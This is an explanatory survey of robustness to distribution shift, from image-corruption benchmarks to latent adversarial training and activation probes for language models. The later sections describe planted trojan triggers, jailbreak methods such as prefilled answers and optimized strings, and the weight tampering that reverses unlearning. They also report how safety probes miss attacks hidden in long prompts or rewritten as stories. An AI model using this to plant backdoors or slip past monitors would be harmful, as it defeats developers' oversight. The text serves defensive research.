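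Real networks only approximate complete collapse, and earlier layers tend to keep more variation within each class, which is another reason to add the noise early, as MixStyle does. SFA-A also has a fixed component that doesn't shrink with the spread. A developer could record the within-class spread during training and stop updating the noise once the spread starts to vanish, though the old estimate would fit the network less and less well as training continued.

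### Using labelled environments

Since the spread can't identify the spurious feature, other methods look for evidence in how the training data were collected.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) needs a group label for each training example, such as "dog on grass" or "cat on sofa". It minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group. Suppose that 95% of the training animals appear on their usual background. A classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 5% of the images overall, but every dog on a sofa. A classifier that uses only shape might misclassify 16% of the images in every group. Ordinary training selects the background classifier, while group DRO selects the shape classifier.

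Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Change is Hard* that minimizing the worst group's loss is equivalent to guarding against every possible mixture of the groups. The robustness set contains any change in the groups' proportions, but no group missing from the list. If the training set had no dogs on sofas and no cats on grass, the background classifier would make no mistakes in either remaining group, and group DRO would favor it too.

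Their experiments on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records fit this limit. Rebalancing the data used to train the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data had attributes absent from training. Group DRO averaged 46.2% on the three datasets with missing attributes, against 46.5% for ordinary training. It had no attribute labels in those runs and could balance only the classes, so the results don't show how well it could do with full information about the known groups.

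*Risk extrapolation*, or V-REx, needs to know only which environment each example came from. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, V-REx minimizes

Σ R_e + β Var(R_e)

The second term penalizes a model whose loss differs between environments. Suppose that the background matches the animal in 90% of the images in one environment and 80% in another. A background classifier then has error rates of 10% and 20%, while a shape classifier has 25% in both. If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training selects the background classifier, because its losses sum to 0.30 and the shape classifier's sum to 0.50. The variance is 0.0025 for the background classifier and zero for the shape classifier, so V-REx selects shape once β exceeds 80. The shape classifier would do better in a new environment where the background matches only 10% of the time, which no mixture of the two training environments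 could produce.

But if the background matches 90% of the time in both environments, the variance is zero and V-REx does not favour shape, whatever β is. V-REx needs environments in which the strength of the misleading relation already varies. In *OoD-Bench*, V-REx raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 29.9% to 56.3%, with settings chosen on the test environment, but made almost no difference on CelebA or NICO.

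Removing everything that varies between environments can also discard useful information. Two hospitals may apply different criteria for pneumonia, for example, in which case the hospital directly affects the label. Slavutsky and Blei therefore model the differences instead of suppressing them. For a yes-or-no label, a simple version of their model is

P(Y = 1 | x, e) = logistic(bᵀf(x) + γ_e), with γ_e ~ N(0, σ²)

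The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Every hospital shares the network f and the weights b, and γ_e raises or lowers the probability of a diagnosis at hospital e. The method estimates σ from the training hospitals and averages over γ_e for a new hospital. Averaging changes how confident the prediction is, but not whether it is yes or no.

They tested the method on four tasks that require predicting whether a molecule will be active in a laboratory screening test, with new molecular structures as the unseen environments. Its accuracy ranged from 77% to 91%, higher than ordinary training, V-REx and two other methods on all four tasks. On two of the tasks, its accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition. A model that always predicts the more common label would produce that pattern, so accuracy alone may overstate how well the method works here.

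The model also assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training environments and differ from them mainly by a constant. If every training hospital treats adults, σ describes how much adult hospitals differ from one another. A children's hospital could differ by far more, or the same shadow on an X-ray could indicate a different disease there, and the fitted σ would reflect neither possibility.

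## Does robustness to one set of unseen shifts carry over to another?

Developers cannot test a model on shifts they haven't foreseen, so they test it on shifts that its training data lacked and hope that robustness to those carries over to others. Researchers have studied whether it does most closely with image corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog. In these studies, robustness depends a lot on how closely the test corruptions resemble the distortions in the training set.

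### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by distorting the photographs that ImageNet reserves for validation. It has 15 distortions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
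- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each distortion comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Some distortions are much harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If E_s,c is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the *corruption error* is

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c (network) / Σ_s E_s,c (AlexNet)

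Suppose a network misclassifies 30%, 36%, 42%, 50% and 64% of foggy images at the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 65%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, 222/370, or 60%. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

A network can lower its mean corruption error (mCE) just by classifying clean images more accurately. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which uses only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. By that measure, robustness declined between AlexNet and ResNet, even though the newer networks made fewer errors overall.

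"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on its 15 test corruptions, partly because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur didn't prepare a network for other kinds. But it allows training on other distortions, even uniform noise, which can look much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

Speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, isn't among the 15 corruptions either. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), training with it lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 68.3%. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from the three noise corruptions, while the errors for zoom blur, fog and brightness stayed the same. The network hadn't trained on any of the 15 corruptions, but some resembled speckle noise much more than others did.

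### Distance to the nearest training distortion

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) set out to measure this resemblance in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, beginning with motion blur. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using one type of simple transformation and overlaying several random versions of it on the same image. None of the transformations was a blur, but geometric ones, such as sideways shifts, still made the networks much better at recognizing motion-blurred images, while colour changes didn't help. Several shifted copies of an image, overlaid, look rather like motion blur.

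To compare distortions in general, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained in the ordinary way. Let f̂(x) be that layer's representation of image x. They describe a transformation t by the average change it causes:

f(t) = average over images of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

The *minimal sample distance*, or MSD, between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

MSD = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

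The average is over random instances c of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used 100 instances and searched 100,000 sampled augmentations for the closest one.

Mintun and colleagues chose the closest sample rather than the average because of a toy experiment. They trained networks on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise was almost zero. Suppose that on some scale motion blur moves the representation to 0 and impulse noise moves it to 10. If 1% of the training images have impulse noise, the average training distortion lies at 0.1, which is 9.9 units from impulse noise. The closest training distortion is at distance zero, which fits the low error much better. They expected this result because networks can often memorize rare examples.

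The main experiment used nine simple transformations, five geometric and four of colour, whose subsets give 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. A network was trained with each scheme and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

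These correlations don't prove that closeness lowers the error. A scheme with more transformations has more chances to produce a near match, and it might also lower the error for some unrelated reason. Mintun and colleagues addressed most of this objection in another experiment. They drew 100,000 distortions from AugMix, ranked them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets of equal size. About 100 of the closest distortions were enough to beat ordinary AugMix training, which normally uses about five million. With larger subsets, the closest distortions improved accuracy by about one point over ordinary AugMix, and the most distant ones reduced it by about five.

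### A second set of corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues tested this with two new benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, then assembled many candidate sets of ten. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within one percentage point of its error on the original benchmark. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from the original corruptions. The ten for ImageNet include a checkerboard, concentric waves and sparkles. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

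The methods they compared distort images in quite different ways:

- AutoAugment learns which image operations most improve ordinary accuracy.
- Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of artworks.
- Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches.
- ANT trains a second network to produce harmful noise.
- DeepAugment passes each image through an image-processing network while randomly damaging that network's weights and activations.

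The table shows average error rates in percent, not divided by AlexNet's errors. "Gain kept" is the improvement on the new corruptions as a share of the improvement on the old ones, both measured against ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain kept | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
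| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% | – | – | – |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% | – | – | – |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% | – | – | – |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% | – | – | – |

All the methods still beat ordinary training, but all lost part of their gain. AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C and differ by more than four points on the new set. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest of the methods, lost the most. On CIFAR-10 it even raised the error on images with colour fringes from 43% to 60%. (The last three rows come from networks that other researchers had trained with different settings, so their gains are less certain.)

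The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation, and the changes in their error ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1. Another possible explanation is that researchers had tuned some of the methods on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment, whose designers aimed for ordinary accuracy, kept the largest share of its gain, as one would expect if tuning played a part.

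The new set still partly resembles the old one. Nearly half of AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from one corruption, blue noise, on which its error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues point out that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their distance measure may have missed this. On inverse sparkles, AugMix improved by only 0.3 points. The new set has only ten corruptions, so one or two can decide the result. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be within 0.2 points of ordinary training.

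Some later work has taken into account how closely the test shifts resemble the training ones. *PRIME* (2021) compares distances and reports that its augmentations come closer to ImageNet-C than AugMix's do, which it suggests may explain its higher accuracy. *NoisyMix* (2022) gives its average on ImageNet-C both with and without the noise corruptions. But *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the 15 corruptions and tests the second on four extra ones from the same benchmark, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues had already warned that these extras are too similar to the original 15 to serve as a separate test.

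### From artificial distortions to natural ones

*The Many Faces of Robustness* makes the best case that robustness gains carry over. Hendrycks and colleagues collected new test sets of natural images, including ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. They also trained networks to recognize types of business from pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on storefronts in France. The scores below are error rates in percent for a ResNet-50.

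| Training | Artificial blur (ImageNet-C) | Real blur | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Storefronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – |

Methods that help with artificial blur also help with real blur, and they rank in nearly the same order, but the size of the gain carries over less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. The gains on ImageNet-R are more surprising, because neither method imitates embroidery or origami. Hendrycks and colleagues think that distorting the textures in photographs makes a network rely less on texture, which helps with any image whose textures are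 unusual.

Robustness to other shifts did not carry over to storefronts in France. The ordinary network's error was 27.2% on new storefronts from North America and about twice that in France. No augmentation changed the French error much, and style transfer and DeepAugment increased it. French buildings and shop signs look different from North American ones, and changing an image's texture or colour doesn't reproduce those differences.

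The results were similar for photographs of clothing in which the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom or the amount hidden from view had changed. Averaged over eight such shifts, AugMix raised mean average precision from 55.1 to 57.3. But it raised the score on unshifted photographs even more, from 77.6 to 80.4, so the network became better at recognizing clothes without becoming more robust. One exception was clothes that nobody was wearing, for which style transfer raised the score from 50.5 to 58.4. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data raised it to 11.4%.

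Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural ones that look similar, but probably not to others. This would reconcile the results for real blur with earlier studies that found no benefit from artificial corruptions. It also fits the failure on the French storefronts, although neither group measured the distance between those images and the augmented ones.

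### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Jeon and colleagues' large comparison, described in the previous section, seems to contradict this, since methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others. The way they built the shifts may explain the difference. They chose three attributes in each of their controlled datasets, such as the colour of an object or its background, and used the same three for every type of shift. Colour might correlate with the label in one training set and be unevenly distributed in another, while some colours might be missing from a third. A network that ignores colour will do well in all three cases. Their comparison therefore tests transfer between different ways one attribute can mislead a network, while ImageNet-C-bar and the French storefronts test transfer to new attributes.

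Pixel noise can also help with a change of style. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) add Gaussian or impulse noise to every image in one epoch out of every few, and train on clean images in the rest. This improved results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Both types of noise are among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so ImageNet-R is the more convincing test. Accuracy on clean images also rose, so some of the improvement on ImageNet-R's renditions may come from a better classifier overall.

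Theory gives little reason to expect transfer to distant shifts. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove that under certain assumptions the error on a target distribution T is, with high probability, less than

error on the augmented training data + ½ Div(D, T) + a complexity term

The bound's complexity term shrinks when the augmentation covers a wider neighbourhood around each training image. No augmentation changes the middle term, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training distribution D and the target T assign to the same event. If D contains only photographs and T only sketches, the event "this is a sketch" has probability 0 under D and 1 under T, so the middle term is 1. The bound then gives no information about the error rate, which can never exceed 1.

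Large training sets create a different problem, because they may already contain the kinds of distortion used in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and compression are so common on the web that ImageNet-C is no longer new to a model trained on web images. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in a network's representations. The distance from LAION, a huge collection of web images, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. LAION-C has six deliberately odd distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures or covering it with stickers.

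A large vision transformer pretrained on LAION recognized 99.8% of undistorted images from 16 broad classes, but an average of only 57% across six distortions. After Li and colleagues trained it further on those distortions, its average rose to 88%. A test score can therefore depend heavily on whether the model has already trained on the distortions being tested. Still, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions without this extra training, so recent models have probably also become more robust to distortions they weren't trained on.

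ImageNet-R is a test set of renditions, such as drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's collectors had excluded. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet lowered its error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. With a larger network, pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered the error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that renditions are common on Instagram, so they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was still a distribution shift for that network.

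### Noise in feature statistics

DSU and related methods have no list of distortions to compare with a benchmark's, but their perturbations still resemble some shifts more than others. The clearest example is pAdaIN, which swaps feature statistics between images. It lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.8%, with average corruption error falling by 2.3 points for noise, 3.0 for weather, 3.8 for blur and 6.5 for digital distortions.

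Nuriel and colleagues expected the method to help most with corruptions that change an image's global statistics, such as brightness or contrast. They report that it helped least with noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mainly alter fine detail. Their scores support this for noise and for contrast, where the corruption error fell by 6 points. But the error fell most on pixelated images, by 11 points, and it fell as much for JPEG compression as for contrast.

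Pixelation also accounted for about a quarter of DSU's gain on ImageNet-C. This may be because feature statistics inside a network capture more than colour and contrast. Pixelation replaces fine detail with flat squares, so a channel that responds to fine texture may respond more weakly across the whole image. That would change the channel's mean even though the image's overall colour stays the same.

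The weak results on noise may come from swapping feature statistics, rather than from a limit of the statistics themselves. Swapping can only produce statistics that some training image already has, and clean photographs may have none like those of a very noisy image. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) instead perturbs the statistics in the direction that most increases the loss. Adding this to AugMix lowered the average error on shot noise from 59% to 54%, with most of the benefit at the higher severities.

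When Nuriel and colleagues added pAdaIN to AugMix, there was little sign of extra robustness. One network's error fell by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100-C, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, but it fell more, by 3.7 points, on clean images. For another network, the error fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.0 on clean images. A test on sketches of ImageNet's objects gives slightly better evidence of transfer, since pAdaIN by itself raised accuracy from 24.5% to 26.0% on the sketches and by 0.6 points on ordinary photographs.

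DSU's gain on PACS sketches may therefore show only that its noise moved the network's representations in roughly the direction that sketches do. If so, the gain is real but is only weak evidence that DSU would help on data from a new hospital or country.

The minimal sample distance could help to check this. A developer would fix one random draw of the noise, apply it to 100 training images and average the change in the last hidden layer. They would repeat this for many draws and find the one closest to the change that a given shift causes. If accuracy improved only on shifts where this distance was small, the gains would be poor evidence about more distant shifts. The measure would need some adjustment first, because it predicted error least well for brightness. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to brightness being a single statistic that varies a lot between images, which is the kind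 of property that DSU perturbs.

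## Does perturbing internal activations protect language models against unforeseen failures?

Text can't change gradually, as an image does when it gets slightly blurrier, because a language model reads text as discrete *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token prompts, so developers can't list the ones that will make a model misbehave. But the model turns each token into a vector of numbers, and each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's. These representations, which language-model researchers usually call *activations*, are continuous, so a training procedure can push them in any direction by any amount.

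Perturbing activations may make it easier to produce some failures that nobody has found by searching prompts. But many perturbed activations correspond to no real text, so the model also trains against failures that could never happen.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained models under the most harmful perturbation they could find within a size limit. Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits a network in two. The first part, f, computes the activations at a chosen layer, and the second part, g, turns them into an output. With θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, the objective is

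min over θ of Σ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Each training step has three stages:

1. Compute the activations f(xᵢ) for a training example.
2. Move the perturbation δᵢ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrink it back if it is longer than ε, and repeat.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed activations.

Volpi and colleagues' method for images has a similar objective, but it alters the image itself and uses the representation only to measure distance.

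DSU and SFA choose the direction of their noise at random, which raises the loss far less than a worst-case perturbation of the same length, as in the earlier 512-channel example. The gap is wider in Llama-2-7B, the largest model Casper and colleagues used. It has 4,096 numbers per token, so a small random perturbation would have to be about 64 times as long as a worst-case one to have the same effect.

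LAT doesn't base its limit on perturbation size, ε, on the training spread either. Casper and colleagues tried several values and acknowledge that ε is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. They also clip the perturbed activations to the lowest and highest values in the batch. If all neurons share that range, as their description suggests, a neuron that normally stays small can still move far outside its own range.

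They also chose the layer by trial and error. Early layers gave the best results, the third of 24 in one language model and the fourth of 32 in another.

### Hidden triggers and new attacks

Casper and colleagues planted *trojans* in each model. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a keyword or a patch on an image, that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker. They then trained the model further on clean data without the triggers and checked whether it still responded to them. They also tested the models on kinds of attack absent from training.

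They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the pixels of an image or the vectors that represent the input tokens, and with random perturbations of the same length applied to the same layer as LAT.

For each method, they plotted robustness against accuracy on ordinary data for many training runs and measured the area under the curve formed by the best results. On ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for 18 new attacks and for patch triggers. For triggers that were natural features of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. LAT also beat random perturbation in all three tests.

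The advantage was much smaller for text. One task used the classifier DeBERTa-v3-large to recognize descriptions of people being injured. For new attacks written by people, LAT's improvement was 1.1% greater than adversarial training's, and for trojans it was 1.0% greater. LAT beat both alternatives only among models that balanced robustness and ordinary accuracy.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable responses, planted eight triggers, and then trained it on acceptable responses only. On one of the two datasets they used, LAT removed the triggers better than adversarial training but was no better at removing unacceptable responses. On the other, the results were the other way round, although the triggers were the same. Each of the three methods made the model respond more strongly to a trigger than before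 in some runs.

The best points on each curve also came from many combinations of size limit and training time. Casper and colleagues could identify them because they knew the triggers. A developer who didn't know the trigger might choose one of the runs that made it stronger.

### Uneven activation scales

A single size limit treats every number in an activation vector alike, but those numbers have very different ranges. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, so the vectors tend to grow in magnitude from layer to layer. A few dimensions also often have values many times larger than the rest.

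Suppose one of 4,096 activation dimensions has a standard deviation of 50 across the training set, and each of the others has a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise with the same total variance as the activations, divided equally among the dimensions, has a standard deviation of about 0.93 in each. That is nearly twice the normal variation of the small dimensions and about 2% of the variation of the large one. Scaling the noise to each dimension's standard deviation avoids this mismatch, but puts 71% of the noise variance in a single dimension.

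Differences between layers cause a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version of LAT with the same limit of 6.0 at the input vectors and at layers 8, 16 and 24. That limit allows a 60% change where the activation vector has a length of 10, but only a 6% change where it has a length of 100. Casper and colleagues avoided this when they compared layers by setting the limit to a fixed share of the activations' length.

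Few studies of language models have scaled perturbations to the measured spread of activations, and the closest tests are in the appendices of two LAT papers. In the first, Casper and colleagues multiplied each neuron's perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation across the batch. They did this for random perturbations as well as for LAT, so one of their baselines was essentially DSU's noise applied to individual neurons. They found no clear difference between the scaled and unscaled versions on any of the three tasks. For LAT, this may be because the search for the worst direction matters more than the shape of the limit on the perturbation. It may also be because they perturbed early layers, where the neurons' scales could be more even.

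In the second test, from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They measured how activations varied across passages from the books and rewritten versions without the distinctive names, then allowed larger perturbations in the directions with more variance. With this scaled version of LAT, the model forgot less than with ordinary LAT but kept more of its general ability. When the prompt contained a summary of the books, ordinary LAT lowered a score for familiarity with them from 0.116 to 0.039, while the scaled version lowered it only from 0.130 to 0.119. The scaled runs also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which might account for some of the difference.

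Training with noise might also teach a language model to behave well only when the noise is present. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers perturbed a model's activations at one sentence and asked the model which kind of perturbation they had used. Models can recognize the two kinds, so they could in principle learn to make their behavior depend on the noise, though this experiment didn't test that.

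### Aiming at a known failure

Casper and colleagues' perturbations push the model away from the right answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. Sheshadri and colleagues developed *targeted* LAT, in which the perturbation makes a specific bad response more likely, such as compliance with a dangerous request. They then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation. They perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation's size at each layer.

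The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first four rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| The attacker begins the model's answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimized strings of text | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
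| Optimized strings with many examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

None of these attacks appeared in training, so the protection carried over to new kinds of prompt. LAT lowered the general knowledge score by 2.6 points and took about nine times as much computation as refusal training. The version in the table also perturbs the input vectors, so the deeper perturbations may not account for all of the protection. Untargeted LAT did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against optimized strings and attacks that begin the model's answer.

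Targeted LAT also removed hidden triggers more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful responses. A separate model scored the responses, higher for safer ones. For one trigger, the score was −12.9 in the original model, −8.7 after ordinary training to prefer harmless responses, and 2.7 when that training included LAT. When the trigger was absent, the trained model scored about 4.3 with or without LAT.

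Sheshadri and colleagues did this without knowing the trigger, but they needed examples of harmful text. Targeted LAT therefore prepares a model for unforeseen *inputs* that cause a failure its developers have already thought of, but it can't target a failure that nobody has described.

### Lasting robustness and lost ability

Protection that works against prompts may not survive further training. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to improve two methods of *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They then trained the models repeatedly on just two examples of the removed material. On average, this closed 60% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original when LAT was used, and 75% when it was not.

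A larger test the next year was less favourable. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. One of them, RMU, trains the model to map text on the unwanted topic to a random vector. Adding LAT to RMU lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the model has lost the unwanted knowledge and nothing else. After the most effective attack on its weights or activations, the version with LAT answered 64% of questions on the topic correctly, compared with 57% for RMU alone. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT improved RMU, but on a different model. Casper worked on both studies, so bias against LAT is unlikely to explain the difference.

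No method in the comparison both preserved the model's general abilities and had a lasting effect. For every method that preserved those abilities, at most 16 steps of further training restored over 30 percentage points of accuracy on the unwanted topic.

Perturbing activations may still help find weaknesses. Across 65 unlearned models, those more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks through prompts. Che and colleagues hadn't used those prompts in training, so the perturbations gave some indication of how vulnerable a model would be to attacks it wasn't trained on.

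*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined LAT with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding LAT made little difference overall, though it helped against some prompt-based attacks. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protection, with or without LAT. When O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the dangerous material from the training data, the resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on related text. But developers can remove only topics they have thought of, and these models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

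The evidence is mixed on how much LAT reduces a model's usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their protected Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), a Llama-3-8B protected with LAT refused 28.5% of the questions in a test for excessive refusal, compared with 39.5% for plain refusal training and 16.5% for circuit breaking. The second test's questions probably sounded more dangerous. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a calibration step to reduce such refusals. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that LAT needs more than 150,000 examples and cites earlier work as evidence that LAT can severely reduce usefulness.

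Later work keeps the basic idea but changes how the model is trained. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains small corrections to the activations instead of all the weights, and concludes that these corrections should avoid very late layers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a second model to generate a wider range of harmful prompts, then perturbs their input vectors. LAT is one of its baselines. Its larger model has 14 billion parameters, and none of these studies protects a larger one, so it remains uncertain how well LAT would work on the leading models of 2026.

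### Classifiers that read activations

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and monitor its activations for signs of trouble with a *probe*, a small classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation vector by a learned direction and averages the results over the prompt. This adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but a distribution shift can make the probe useless.

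In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using short prompts. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including some with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code around the request. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed.

| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Known methods of evasion | Attacks rewritten as stories |
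|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Attention over short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens pull the average down. Suppose each harmful token scores +3, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages +1. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is close to −1. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others but still misses most of these attacks.

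Kramár and colleagues solved this by scoring every window of ten tokens separately and using the highest score, which is +3 for both prompts in this example. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely. A different probe that used it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long, harmless prompts.

The new probe design solved a problem that Kramár and colleagues knew about, but it hardly helped with attacks rewritten as stories. The new probe missed 42.5% of them, compared with 43.4% for the ordinary attention probe. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad robustness also requires training on more varied data.

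Smaller shifts can also affect probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 63.0, where 50 is chance, for probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the score to 75.3. In *Legible Failures* (2026), however, a probe for errors stayed more reliable than the model's own confidence on all six models tested, under each of three shifts, though each shift changed only one thing, such as the vocabulary.

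### When the correlation reverses

A probe can also learn the wrong direction by relying on a spurious feature, such as the style of the prompt. If most harmful prompts in its training data use role-play to disguise the request and most harmless ones are direct, the probe could detect role-play instead of harm.

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), Karlekar, Shi and colleagues tested this on four language models. In one task, a probe had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. During training, 95% of the harmful requests were disguised and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. Three test sets kept, removed and reversed this correlation, so a probe that detected only whether a request was disguised would be right about 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, respectively.

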